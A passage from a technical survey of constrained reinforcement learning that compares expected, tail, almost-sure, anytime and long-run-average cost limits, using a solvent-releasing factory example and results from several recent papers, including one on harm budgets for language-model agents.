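The designer can keep the chance of reaching 100 units at or below 1% by setting the budget for the expected total at 1 unit. This is safe but very restrictive, because a factory that behaved the same way on every run could use only 1% of the ground's capacity.

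The problem also arises for software agents that handle many separate requests. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) argues that an expected-cost constraint does not directly express whether each request stays within its budget.

### How large the worst episodes are

In October 2026, Samuel Tetteh and Cody Fleming measured this gap in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They used simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the worst ten to get the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level. They called a policy tail-safe if its CVaR was at most 25, which still allows some episodes to exceed the budget.

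The first experiment tested five standard algorithms that constrain expected cost: CPO, FOCOPS, and versions of SAC, TRPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The robots had to reach a goal or press buttons while avoiding hazards. On the easiest task, PointGoal1, three of the algorithms earned returns of about 25, but their mean costs of 47 to 52 exceeded the budget, and their worst episodes averaged 110 to 134. CPO's mean cost of 19 was within the budget, but its worst episodes averaged 139 and its return was only 2.9. On the two harder tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1, the worst episodes averaged 246 to 455, and no policy on any of the three tasks kept the average cost of its worst episodes within the budget.

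Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stronger kinds of constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs:

- a learned test of whether the agent could still avoid violations, which decided when it should pursue reward
- the unspent budget as part of the state, with a penalty once the agent had exceeded it
- a multiplier that rose with the cost of the worst recent episodes
- a prediction of the whole range of future costs for each action, with a penalty on the high end

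As the constraint tightened, the returns of all four fell towards zero, while their worst episodes stayed far above the budget.

The last experiment added running robots, which incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. It included OQ-SAC, an algorithm that penalizes the high end of predicted costs but explores actions that look promising under optimistic estimates. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, averaged over separate training runs:

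| Task | OQ-SAC: mean cost | OQ-SAC: worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian: mean cost | SAC-Lagrangian: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0 | 0 | 308 | 597 |
| Hopper (running) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 70 | 97 |
| Ant (running) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (running) | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 58 | 358 | 55 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 99 | 397 | 45 | 245 |
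| CarButton1 (navigation) | 88 | 468 | 49 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | 20 | 204 | 8 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the running tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On PointPush1, both algorithms met the budget on average, but neither was tail-safe.

The success on the running tasks doesn't depend on OQ-SAC's particular design. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, OQ-SAC remained tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming removed either the penalty on high predicted costs or the optimistic exploration. SAC-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on both tasks when they trained it with a limit of 10 or 5 instead of 25, though they trained it only once per setting.

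Whether the tail could be controlled seems to depend on how often an episode can be both safe and productive. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes were productive, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. A running robot can always slow down, but a navigating robot may have to go where there are hazards. However, at least one algorithm controlled the tail on each running task and none did on any navigation task, so other differences between the two groups of tasks could also explain the results.

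Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27, while the average cost of its worst episodes was 41, 82 and 177. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, but the worst tenth still had an average cost of 116. A high share of safe episodes therefore doesn't rule out severe ones. Each setting had only one training run, so the results don't establish how the number of hazards affects cost in the worst episodes.

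### Training on one sum, scoring on another

The algorithms that Tetteh and Fleming tested learn from discounted costs but are evaluated on undiscounted totals, and the same behavior can rank very differently under the two sums. At γ = 0.99, 25 unsafe steps at the start of a 1,000-step episode have a discounted cost of 22.2, while 25 at the end have one of 0.0012, although the undiscounted total is 25 in both cases. The equivalent discounted limit of about 2.5 forbids the first pattern but barely restricts the second.

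The learner estimates future costs afresh from every state it visits, so an unsafe step at the end of an episode still counts in full against the action that immediately causes it. The mismatch matters most when a cost comes long after its cause, since an unsafe step 400 steps later has a weight of only 0.018. Some algorithms adjust the Lagrange multiplier using the actual costs of recent episodes. This can correct the overall strength of the penalty, but it doesn't show the learner which early action caused a late cost.

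Setting the cost discount to 1 would remove the mismatch, but it can make learning unstable. *SaFormer* (2023) compares algorithms that learn from recorded data. With undiscounted costs, two algorithms that estimate the value of each action became extremely unstable and failed to meet the cost limit. The paper's own algorithm, which generates actions from a sequence that includes the cost limit, stayed within it.

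A good undiscounted score is therefore direct evidence about a policy's behavior over the tested episode length, even if training used a different constraint. A bad score is harder to interpret. The failures on the navigation tasks could mean that no policy is both safe and productive there, or that training on discounted costs didn't find one. One of the four stronger constraints tracked the undiscounted budget and also failed, which suggests that training on discounted costs isn't the whole explanation. But Tetteh and Fleming tried it in only four settings, all on PointGoal1.

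## Tracking the remaining budget during operation

A policy that has no record of its past costs must act the same way with 90 units of budget left as with none. The usual remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. Under a total budget D, the remaining budget starts at z_0 = D and falls by the cost of each step:

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

The policy can then take every profitable action while z_t is large and become selective, or stop, as it runs low.

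### From one total to a moving limit

The remaining budget also turns a constraint on a whole run into a check on each step. Wachi and colleagues prove that, if no cost is negative, a run stays within its budget exactly when

c_t ≤ z_t for every t

First suppose the whole run costs at most D. Later costs can't reduce the total, so the costs up to and including step t also come to at most D. Subtracting the costs before step t from both sides gives c_t ≤ z_t. Conversely, suppose c_t ≤ z_t at every step. Then z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t is never negative, so the running total, including the final sum, never exceeds D.

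Only the first half requires nonnegative costs. In the earlier example, the factory releases 150 units and later removes 50, so it meets the limit of 100 on the final total but fails the check at the 101st unit, when the damage begins. With a discount factor γ below 1, the same proof works if the update divides by γ, but the limit then grows while the budget goes unused.

Unlike a constant per-step limit, z_t depends on the history of the run. Two identical factories can have different limits on the same day because one has released more than the other. The budget and the step-by-step check are equivalent on each run, so one holds almost surely if and only if the other does.

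For a budget in expectation, Wachi and colleagues derive only E[c_t] ≤ E[z_t], which compares averages over runs. The factory's policy of tossing a coin to release either nothing or 200 units satisfies this condition. Its average release of 0.5 units a day never exceeds the average remaining budget, but if the coin lands tails, the controller keeps releasing for 100 days after the budget for that run is used up.

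### What the factory gains

Suppose the factory will run for 400 days, the solvent is permanent, and no run may release more than D = 100 units. Each day there is a 25% chance of an order that needs 1 unit of solvent, independent of the other days. The factory can fill an order in full, in part or not at all.

A controller that observes its remaining budget can fill every order until it has released 100 units. It releases an average of 96.5 units rather than 100 only because some runs have fewer than 100 orders.

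A controller that observes only the date and that day's order must stay within an almost-sure budget even if an order arrives every day, which is extremely unlikely but possible. The amounts it would release in response to orders on the 400 days can therefore add up to at most 100 units. Since an order arrives on only a quarter of the days on average, the total release averages at most 25 units.

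| Controller | Average release | Runs above 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| observes its budget and fills orders until the budget is gone | 96.5 | none |
| doesn't observe its budget and fills a quarter of each order | 25 | none |
| doesn't observe its budget and fills every order | 100 | 47% |

The last controller meets a budget of 100 in expectation, yet nearly half of its runs damage the groundwater. Tracking the remaining budget prevents all of these violations and lowers average profit by 3.5 units. The loss from not tracking it can be much larger than in this example. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) proves that policies that don't keep track of past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

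Tracking the remaining budget helps because runs differ. If an order arrived every day, the controller could work out the remaining budget from the date alone. A controller that measures the solvent in the ground may not need a separate record either, because z_t equals 100 − H_t when harm is permanent and the ground starts clean. But if harm fades, many different totals can produce the same reading of 60 units, so a total budget needs its own record.

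### Reserving budget for unavoidable costs

The condition c_t ≤ z_t must hold at the current step and at every future step. A controller that checks only the current cost can use up its budget and then face a cost it cannot avoid.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, solve this problem for damage that comes in single units. Each step causes either 0 or 1 unit of damage, and no run may suffer more than Δ units. For every state s and action a, they compute the minimal budget k*(s,a), the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take the action and still be certain of meeting the limit:

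k*(s,a) = max_{s′} [d(s,a,s′) + min_{a′} k*(s′,a′)]

The formula takes a maximum over every next state s′ with positive probability, because the environment may produce the worst of them, and a minimum over later actions, because the agent can choose the best. The term d is 1 if damage can occur on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm starts with k* = 0 everywhere and applies the formula until the values stop changing. The agent may then take an action only if the action's minimal budget is no larger than the remaining budget.

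Probabilities don't appear in the formula, so the agent only has to learn which transitions are possible. If each of them has a probability of at least μ, then

N ≥ (1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/ε)

samples of every action in every state are enough to find them all with probability 1−ε, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 5 actions, μ = 1% and ε = 1%, that is about 1,600 samples each. But if the rarest accident has a probability of one in a million, it is 16 million. Until an accident appears in the samples, the algorithm treats it as impossible.

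Castellano and colleagues use a choice between two actions to show how a budget that must hold on every run differs from an expected budget. Going left earns 1 unit of reward and causes 1 unit of damage, while going right ends the run. With a budget of Δ = 5, an agent that tracks its damage goes left five times and then right. An agent without memory must go right immediately, because any chance of going left would eventually produce a sixth unit of damage on some run.

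Under an expected budget of 5, a memoryless agent can go left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its damage averages 5 but exceeds 5 in a third of its runs. The agent that counts to five also meets the expected budget and earns the same on average, so the two policies rank equally under this constraint.

Learning also uses up budget. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, consider an agent that tries out machines and discards each one the first time it causes damage. The agent eventually finds every unsafe machine, incurring one unit of damage from each. If the damage is permanent, the designer has to deduct those units from the budget before the useful work begins.

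### Training with an account in the state

Sauté RL, a method by Sootla and colleagues, builds the remaining budget into the environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm with no constraint of its own can train there unchanged. A software wrapper adds the remaining budget, z_t, to what the agent observes and updates it after each step. While z_t is negative, the agent receives a large fixed penalty in place of its usual reward.

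If the penalty were infinite, any policy with a chance of exceeding its budget would have an infinitely bad expected score. A policy with a finite score would therefore meet the budget almost surely, and the best such policy would solve the constrained problem. In practice the penalty has to be finite. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, but a very large penalty can interfere with learning. In their tests with a double pendulum, where a step usually had a cost between 0 and 1, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations. At 10,000 and above some violations returned, which they attribute to numerical problems.

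On the simpler task of swinging up a single pendulum, three standard algorithms trained in this way stayed within the budget on every test run, while algorithms that constrain the average cost did not. On navigation tasks from Safety Gym, however, a few runs of the Sauté policies exceeded the budget. "Almost surely" thus describes the problem the algorithm tries to solve, and a trained neural network may solve it imperfectly. Even 100 test runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of 3% at 95% confidence. The budget-tracking constraint that failed in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments had the same design.

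Sootla and colleagues also tested keeping the penalty but hiding the budget from the agent. On the double pendulum, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed the task worse. On the single pendulum, the change made little difference. Those runs all started from nearly the same position, so the budget changed in a similar way each time and the policy didn't need to observe it.

One policy can serve several budgets because the budget is only a starting value. In tests, a single set of policies trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40, 60 and 80. If the factory's designer discovers 40 units of old solvent in the ground, they could set the starting budget at 60 without retraining the controller.

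Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training, since the agent learns about the limit by exceeding it. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but if the controller trained in the real factory, every release would count against the same 100 units.

### How hard planning becomes

McMahan and Zhu study anytime constraints, which apply the budget to the running total at every step, and require them to hold almost surely.

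The problem is simpler in one respect than limiting the expected cost, because the best policy never needs to choose actions at random. If a random policy meets the constraint, every action it might choose must be safe, so the agent can always pick the most rewarding one.

In general, though, the best policy is hard to compute. McMahan and Zhu show this with the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. At each step, the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The constrained problem is therefore NP-hard even with a single state and two actions. The factory would face this problem if its orders were indivisible and differed in profit per unit of solvent. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets all of them can be NP-hard.

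The difficulty depends on how many running totals can occur. If the factory releases either 0 or 1 unit a day and has a budget of 100, there are only 101 possible totals, and a planner can list an action for every combination of state and total. When releases can be arbitrary decimals, the number of totals can double with each step. McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute on problems with only 15 steps.

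They therefore offer an approximation that rounds each cost down to a multiple of a grid width ℓ. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best exact policy, but over T steps it may exceed the budget by up to Tℓ. With a permitted overrun of 10%, the method solved 100-step problems in about 2 seconds.

Rounding down is risky when harm builds up from small contributions. On a grid of 0.01 units, a factory that releases 0.009 units a day records no cost, yet it puts 9 units in the ground in 1,000 days. McMahan and Zhu's remedy is to subtract the largest possible overrun from the budget, which works only if the run has an end. For 1,000 days on this grid, the overrun could reach 10 units, so the controller would plan with a budget of 90 units instead of 100. A grid of 0.001 units would need a margin of only 1 unit, but the planner would have to handle up to about 100,000 recorded totals.

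### When the environment is random

Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget covers the worst case. Budget-conditioned reachability, the action filter by Brahmanage and Kumar described earlier, permits more actions because it compares the remaining budget with the lowest expected future cost. This works in a deterministic environment, but combining exact budget tracking with expected costs can fail when outcomes are random.

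Suppose the factory has to drain its pipes when it closes, which releases either 2 or 8 units with equal probability. An inspection shortly before closing reveals the amount, and the factory can still produce afterwards. Before the inspection, the least expected future cost is 5 units, so the filter lets the controller produce until it has released 95. If the inspection finds 8 units in the pipes, the total will be 103 even if the factory stops producing. If it finds 2, the controller can use the 3 spare units to bring the total to 100. The average is then 101.5, which exceeds the budget of 100 even if the budget applies only to the average, because the controller has used the spare units that would have offset the excess in the other case.

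Brahmanage and Kumar correct this by changing how the account moves. Let Q(s,a) be the least expected cost from taking action a in state s, and V(s′) the least expected cost from the next state onward. The new account is

z′ = V(s′) + (z − Q(s,a))/γ

After each step, the agent's new account is the minimum the new state requires, whether luck made it high or low, plus the slack from before the step, z − Q(s,a), adjusted for discounting. By the definition of Q, the cost of the step plus γ times the average new account equals the old account, so the expected total cost stays within the original budget.

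The following table compares the rules for the factory, with γ = 1:

| Account and forecast | Released before inspection | Total if pipes hold 2 | Total if pipes hold 8 | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact account, expected future cost | 95 | 100 | 103 | 101.5 |
| corrected account, expected future cost | 95 | 97 | 103 | 100 |
| exact account, worst-case future cost | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

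The corrected account meets the expected budget, but half of its runs still cross the damage threshold. The worst-case rule, which applies Castellano and colleagues' principle to costs of any size, keeps every run at 100. Both allow the factory to produce 95 units on average, so in this example the certainty does not reduce average production. It would if production had to end before the inspection, because the worst-case rule would then leave 6 units unused whenever the pipes held only 2.

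Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on policies learned entirely from recorded data, which avoids new violations during training. In a small grid world, where they could compute the best policy exactly, the method matched that policy when movement was deterministic and earned slightly less when movement was random. Its average cost was within the budget on all 38 benchmark tasks in robotics and driving, and on 16 of them it earned the highest reward of any method that met the budget.

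These are averages, as the theorem would suggest. On PointButton1, the mean cost was 79% of the budget with a reported spread of 210%, so some results must have been well above the budget.

They also trained a ship-steering policy on about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait. In simulations of the busiest traffic, the policy came within 555 meters of another ship in 26% of cases, compared with 30% for the human captains, and completed 88% of its voyages. Three competing methods came that close less often, in 11% to 23% of cases, but completed at most 73% of their voyages. The other ships in the simulation repeated their recorded courses and could not react, so the rates may differ in real traffic.

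### Spreading the budget over the remaining time

All the methods so far allow the agent to spend its whole budget early. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, prevents this with a filter that divides the remaining budget by the remaining time. For a run of T steps, the limit at step t is approximately

τ_t = z_t/(T − t)

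A further factor between 0 and 1 tightens the limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the policy's proposed action has a cost above this limit, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

Tomashevskiy proves that the total stays within the budget if the limits add up to no more than the budget. That condition is stricter than necessary. Since at least one step always remains, τ_t never exceeds z_t, and by the equivalence at the start of this section, that is enough to keep the total within the budget. For example, if the factory releases nothing for the first 500 of 1,000 days, its limit rises from 0.1 to 0.2 units a day. The limits for all 1,000 days can then add up to about 169 units, but the factory still can't release more than 100.

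The rule is a compromise between a constant per-step limit and an unrestricted total. In the earlier example of 200 half-unit orders in 1,000 days, now spaced five days apart, the constant limit allows only 20 of the 100 units, Tomashevskiy's basic rule allows about 46, and the check c_t ≤ z_t allows all 100. For permanent solvent, the slower rules protect no better against crossing the threshold, but they keep some allowance for later days and limit how fast the stock can rise.

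The guarantee assumes that a safe enough substitute always exists. The factory has one, because it can choose to release nothing, but a car that is already too close to another may not. In four driving simulations, the filter cut the average collision rate of an already trained policy from 8.2% to 0.7%. Tomashevskiy compared the filtered policy only with the unfiltered one, so the experiment shows that filtering dangerous actions works, but not whether a limit based on the remaining budget works better than a fixed one.

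### A ledger of estimated harm

In the factory, the amount of each release is known, but a language-model agent that edits files or transfers money can usually only estimate the harm an action might do. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a budget still helps when harm is estimated. Its system estimates each proposed action's probability of failure and, on a scale from 0 to 1, how serious a failure would be. Depending on these estimates and on whether the action is reversible, the system executes the action directly, checks it, tries it in an isolated copy of the environment or asks a person for approval.

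An optional ledger adds up the estimated harm of the actions that the agent executes directly. Let F_t be 1 if the action at step t fails and 0 otherwise, let c_t be the harm if it does, and let r_t be the amount that the ledger records. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected total harm of these actions is at most B if two conditions hold:

- the recorded amounts never add up to more than B
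- at every directly executed step, E[c_t F_t | information at step t] ≤ r_t

The proof adds up the second inequality over all steps and takes the average. The condition requires each entry to be a true upper bound on the expected harm of its action. A well-calibrated estimate doesn't meet this condition, because it is right only on average and is often too low in individual cases.

Zhang and colleagues checked the condition in a simulation with 20 repetitions of 6,000 tasks, each with 20 actions. The ledger recorded the estimated probability of failure times the estimated harm, and this estimate was too low on 54% of the directly executed steps. The actual harm from all directly executed steps exceeded the budget by 10% when the budget was 0.04 per task and by 2% when it was 0.08. The overruns were small, presumably because most overestimates and underestimates canceled out.

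The ledger also made the system less safe for the same amount of computation. The share of tasks with at least one serious failure was 7.0% without the ledger and 11.8% with it, and average harm per task rose from 0.123 to 0.167. Once the ledger was full, the system had to check even low-risk actions late in a task, which used computation that could otherwise have gone to checking riskier actions. The ledger did halve requests for human approval, from 8.7% to 4.3% of actions. All these figures depend on assumed values for how well each kind of check prevents failures.

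This is evidence against using a ledger to decide which actions deserve a check. It is less relevant to a cap on harm that builds up across tasks, because the simulated ledger starts from zero on each task. The ledger also leaves out harm from actions that fail despite a check. That harm came to 0.086 per task in the simulation, about half of the total.

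## Limits on the long-run average

If every useful action has a cost, a total budget eventually forces the agent to stop. An average limit caps the rate of harm instead, so a factory that stays within it can run forever. In expectation, as Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, writes it, the constraint for a single cost reads:

limsup_{T→∞} (1/T) E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_{T−1}] ≤ α

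### Why it suits tasks without end

Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, but Zhang and Ross (2021) point out in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that it favors actions with good near-term results. A long-run average is also finite, and it doesn't favor any period. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* that the designer also doesn't have to choose a horizon or a discount factor. One of their examples is a wireless transmitter that should use as little power as possible while keeping its average delay below a limit.

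A limit on the long-run average also prevents the schedule that gets around a discounted budget. If a factory waits 138 days and then releases 1 unit a day forever, its long-run mean is 1 regardless of the length of the wait, so any limit α below 1 rules the schedule out.

Many learning algorithms for average costs assume that the process is ergodic. For example, *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) assumes that, under every policy, the process can get from any state to any other and doesn't move in a fixed cycle. The long-run average cost is then the same from every starting state and on almost every run, so a limit on its expected value also holds on almost every run.

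Permanent harm breaks this assumption. If the state includes the stock of solvent, no policy can lead from 50 units back to 0. A designer could leave the stock out of the state, but the controller then couldn't react to it.

### Slow growth and long bursts

With α = 0.25, the steady schedule of 0.25 units a day stays at the limit forever, even though permanent solvent reaches 100 units after 400 days and keeps building up.

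Lowering α only delays this, and even α = 0 doesn't bound the total. Suppose the factory releases 1 unit on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. By day T it has released about √T units, so its daily average is about 1/√T, which goes to zero. But the stock reaches 100 on day 10,000 and passes it with the next release.

If harm fades, the average limit does control the average level. Adding up the stock equation over T days gives

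H_T − H_0 = (c_0 + … + c_{T−1}) − δ(H_0 + … + H_{T−1})

The factory can release at most 1 unit a day, so the stock can't grow forever, and the left side divided by T goes to zero. In the long run, therefore,

mean level = mean release/δ

With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.005, the mean level is at most 0.25/0.005 = 50 units, half the damage threshold.

The level on a given day can be much higher. Costs during any finite period add nothing to a long-run mean, so the factory may begin with a burst of any finite length. At maximum release, the stock passes 100 after 139 days. If production then stops for good, the long-run mean is zero.

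Bursts can also recur. A factory that runs at full output for one year in every four has a mean release of 0.25. With δ = 0.005, its stock peaks at 168 units in each cycle and stays above 100 for about 330 days. The limit guarantees only that the stock is above 100 at most half of the time in the long run, since otherwise its mean would exceed 50.

With a different cost, an average limit can cap the probability of ever crossing a threshold. Suppose the solvent is permanent and the cost is 1 for each day on which the stock is above 100, and 0 otherwise. A run that crosses the threshold stays above it, so its long-run mean cost is 1, while a run that never crosses has a mean of 0. The expected mean is therefore the probability of ever crossing, and α = 0.01 caps that probability at 1%. If harm fades, the designer can add to the state a marker that stays on after the first crossing, and set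 the cost to 1 whenever the marker is on.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2026) uses a related conversion. It turns the problem of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, each with a certain probability, into an average-reward problem with an average constraint. Representing permanent harm requires a "multichain" model like the one used here, in which different runs may settle in different parts of the state space.

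### Two limits as γ approaches 1

Designers sometimes treat an average limit as a discounted budget with γ close to 1. Whether this is correct depends on how they set the budget d as γ rises.

If d stays fixed as γ approaches 1, every weight γ^t rises toward 1 and the discounted sum approaches the undiscounted total. The constraint then becomes a total budget of d.

If d rises as α/(1−γ), the constraint is equivalent to

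(1−γ) Σ_t γ^t c_t ≤ α

The weights (1−γ)γ^t add up to 1, so the left side is a weighted mean in which roughly the first 1/(1−γ) steps count most. As γ approaches 1, that period grows without limit and the weighted mean approaches the long-run mean, if that limit exists.

The table shows what the two versions allow when both start from d = 25 at γ = 0.99. "Early burst" is the amount the factory can release at 1 unit a day from day 0. "Wait" is the number of clean days required before it may release 1 unit a day forever.

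| γ | Early burst, d = 25 | Wait, d = 25 | Early burst, d = 0.25/(1−γ) | Wait, d = 0.25/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 28.6 units | 138 days | 28.6 units | 138 days |
| 0.999 | 25.3 units | 3,688 days | 288 units | 1,386 days |
| 0.9999 | 25.0 units | 59,912 days | 2,877 units | 13,863 days |
| limit as γ → 1 | 25 units | never allowed | any finite amount | never allowed |

Raising γ closes the late loophole with either a fixed or a scaled budget. The early burst shrinks to 25 units with a fixed budget, but with a scaled budget it passes the damage threshold well before γ reaches 0.999. A designer who raises γ to protect against late harm and scales the budget to keep the same daily rate therefore gives up protection against early harm.

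Zhang and Ross cite David Blackwell's 1962 result that, without constraints, a policy that is optimal for the discounted sum of rewards is also optimal for the long-run average if γ is close enough to 1. But they add that discounted problems with such a high γ are harder to solve, and that deep learning algorithms typically break down when γ gets too close to 1.

The theory behind CPO also fails. Zhang and Ross prove that its bound on the effect of an update diverges as γ approaches 1, even after multiplying by 1−γ to turn sums into means. They replace it with a bound that depends on how quickly the process moves between states, and use the new bound to train policies for average reward without constraints.

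### ACPO

In 2024, Agnihotri and colleagues extended this approach to constraints to avoid the short-term bias of discounted safety costs. They present their algorithm, Average-Constrained Policy Optimization (ACPO), as the first practical one of its kind for large problems. According to their review, one earlier method had been tried on a queueing network with at most 128 states and another on a grid of 100 cells.

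ACPO can't use ordinary value functions, because undiscounted sums are infinite. It estimates instead how much each state adds to the total compared with the long-run mean J:

V(s) = E[(r_0 − J) + (r_1 − J) + (r_2 − J) + … | start in s]

This sum can be finite because the effect of the starting state wears off. The algorithm estimates the same quantity for cost, then updates the policy much as CPO does, with average cost in place of discounted cost. If no policy near the current one meets the limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that mainly lowers cost.

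The bound on how far an update can overshoot the limit contains a factor of 1/√(1−λ), where λ measures how slowly the effect of the starting state wears off. For the factory, the effect of the starting stock is multiplied by 1−δ each day. If releases don't depend on the stock, the factor in the bound is therefore at least 1/√δ, which is 14 at δ = 0.005 and 100 at δ = 0.0001. If the harm is permanent (δ = 0), the bound gives no guarantee.

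Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on four kinds of simulated task:

- Gather: a robot collects green balls and incurs a cost for red ones.
- Circle: a robot moves in a circle and incurs a cost if the circle is too wide.
- Grid: the agent controls the traffic lights of a small road network, and no light should stay red for more than 5 seconds in a row.
- Bottleneck: the agent steers some of the vehicles in merging traffic, and the others should not be slow for more than 10 seconds.

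Gather and Circle each had a version with a simple point-shaped robot and one with a four-legged "ant". The comparison included CPO and a close variant, PCPO, both trained with γ = 0.999. It also included Zhang and Ross's average-reward algorithm and the standard algorithm PPO, each with a penalty for cost, and a method that turns cumulative limits into limits on states.

With the point robot in Gather, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's and 36.1% higher than PCPO's, and it didn't violate the constraint more. With the ant, ACPO's reward was 41.1% higher than CPO's and 61.5% higher than PCPO's, and it met the constraint. On Grid and Bottleneck, ACPO exceeded the limit more often but did better than the other algorithms. The two algorithms with penalties had the lowest rewards on four of the six tasks and didn't meet the constraint on those four.

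That last comparison is weaker than it looks because Agnihotri and colleagues chose one fixed penalty weight for each task by hand, whereas Lagrangian methods usually adjust the weight during training. On three tasks, no fixed weight met the constraint.

The experiments also provide little evidence about runs without end. Each test run lasted 1,000 steps, and over a fixed number of steps an average limit is the same as a total budget. None of the tasks has a cost that builds up. Once a light turns green, for example, its time on red leaves nothing behind in the environment. If harm is permanent, small overshoots add up. A factory that averages 0.26 units a day instead of 0.25 puts an extra 3.65 units in the ground every year.

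### A violation that grows as √T

In September 2026, Yu and colleagues published an algorithm that learns under an average limit in an unknown environment and stores the cumulative violation in the state. In the factory's terms, the stored number starts at zero and changes by

z_{t+1} = z_t + c_t − α

With α = 0.25, a day of full release raises z by 0.75 and a clean day lowers it by 0.25. z is positive when releases so far exceed the allowance and negative when some of the allowance is unused.

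The agent's reward then includes a charge for raising z and a refund for lowering it:

r_t + Φ(z_t) − Φ(z_{t+1})

The function Φ is zero while z is negative. Above zero it rises slowly at first and then linearly, so each extra unit of excess adds a larger penalty than the last until the increase per unit becomes constant. The penalty per step stays small enough for Yu and colleagues' proof to work, unlike the large fixed penalty in Sauté RL.

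When the rewards add up over T steps, the charges and refunds cancel except for the last term:

total adjusted reward = total reward − Φ(z_T)

A temporary excess therefore costs the agent nothing if later surpluses cancel it before the end.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, two quantities grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. One is the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy that meets the constraint. The other is the violation:

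Violation(T) = Σ_{t<T} (c_t − α)

Earlier algorithms for the same general setting either had bounds that grew faster, such as T^{2/3}, or required a computation that nobody knows how to do efficiently. In ten simulations of 32,000 steps on a small test problem, the new algorithm's violation grew sublinearly with time, while the violations of two competing algorithms grew linearly.

For an average limit, growth as √T is good enough, because the mean excess is about 1/√T and goes to zero. But the total excess never stops growing. If it is exactly √T units, it comes to 10 units after 100 days, 100 after 10,000 days and 1,000 after a million. Harm that nobody can undo depends on the total, and for permanent solvent and a clean start

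H_T = αT + Violation(T)

Either term can exceed the damage threshold. A designer who knows the factory's lifetime could lower α to leave room for learning errors. If the excess is √T and the lifetime is 2,500 days, the errors use up 50 of the threshold's 100 units, so α must be 0.02 instead of 0.04. At 10,000 days, the errors use up all 100 units, and any α above zero is too high.

Setting α to zero doesn't work either, because the theorem requires some policy to stay below the limit by a known margin, which is impossible when costs are never negative. The proven bound also multiplies √T by the square of the number of states and by the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, this factor is 200, so taken at face value the bound exceeds the largest possible violation until step 40,000.

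Although an average limit needs no horizon, the algorithm needs the horizon T in advance to set its parameters. It also assumes that the process is weakly communicating. This is less strict than ergodicity, but it still requires a route back to every state in which a policy could remain. The factory doesn't meet this requirement, because it can remain at 0 units forever by releasing nothing but can't return to 0 once it has released permanent solvent.

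### When surpluses offset excesses

Yu and colleagues measure violation as a signed sum, so slack on one day offsets an excess on another. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) sets a negative total to zero, but only after summing all the steps, so steps within a run can still offset each other. Yu and colleagues list two earlier algorithms with zero violation on long enough runs, but note that for one of them "zero" means that the expected signed total is not positive, which doesn't make every step safe.

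When learning takes place in episodes, it is also common to let episodes below the limit offset those above it. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call this "cancellation of errors" and don't consider it safe in practical applications. Their algorithm keeps the violation over K episodes to the order of √K without relying on cancellation. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) compares the signed sum with a "hard" violation, which adds up only the amounts over the limit. The hard violation is never smaller than the signed sum, and the paper's algorithm keeps it at zero by meeting the limit in every episode.

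Which measure fits a stock better? Suppose δ = 0.005 and α = 0.25, and apply both measures to single days:

| Schedule | Signed violation | Hard violation | Highest stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 units every day | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 unit every fourth day | 0 or close to it | grows by 0.75 every four days | just over 50 |
| 1 unit a day for 160 days, then nothing for 480 days | 0 | 120 | 110 |

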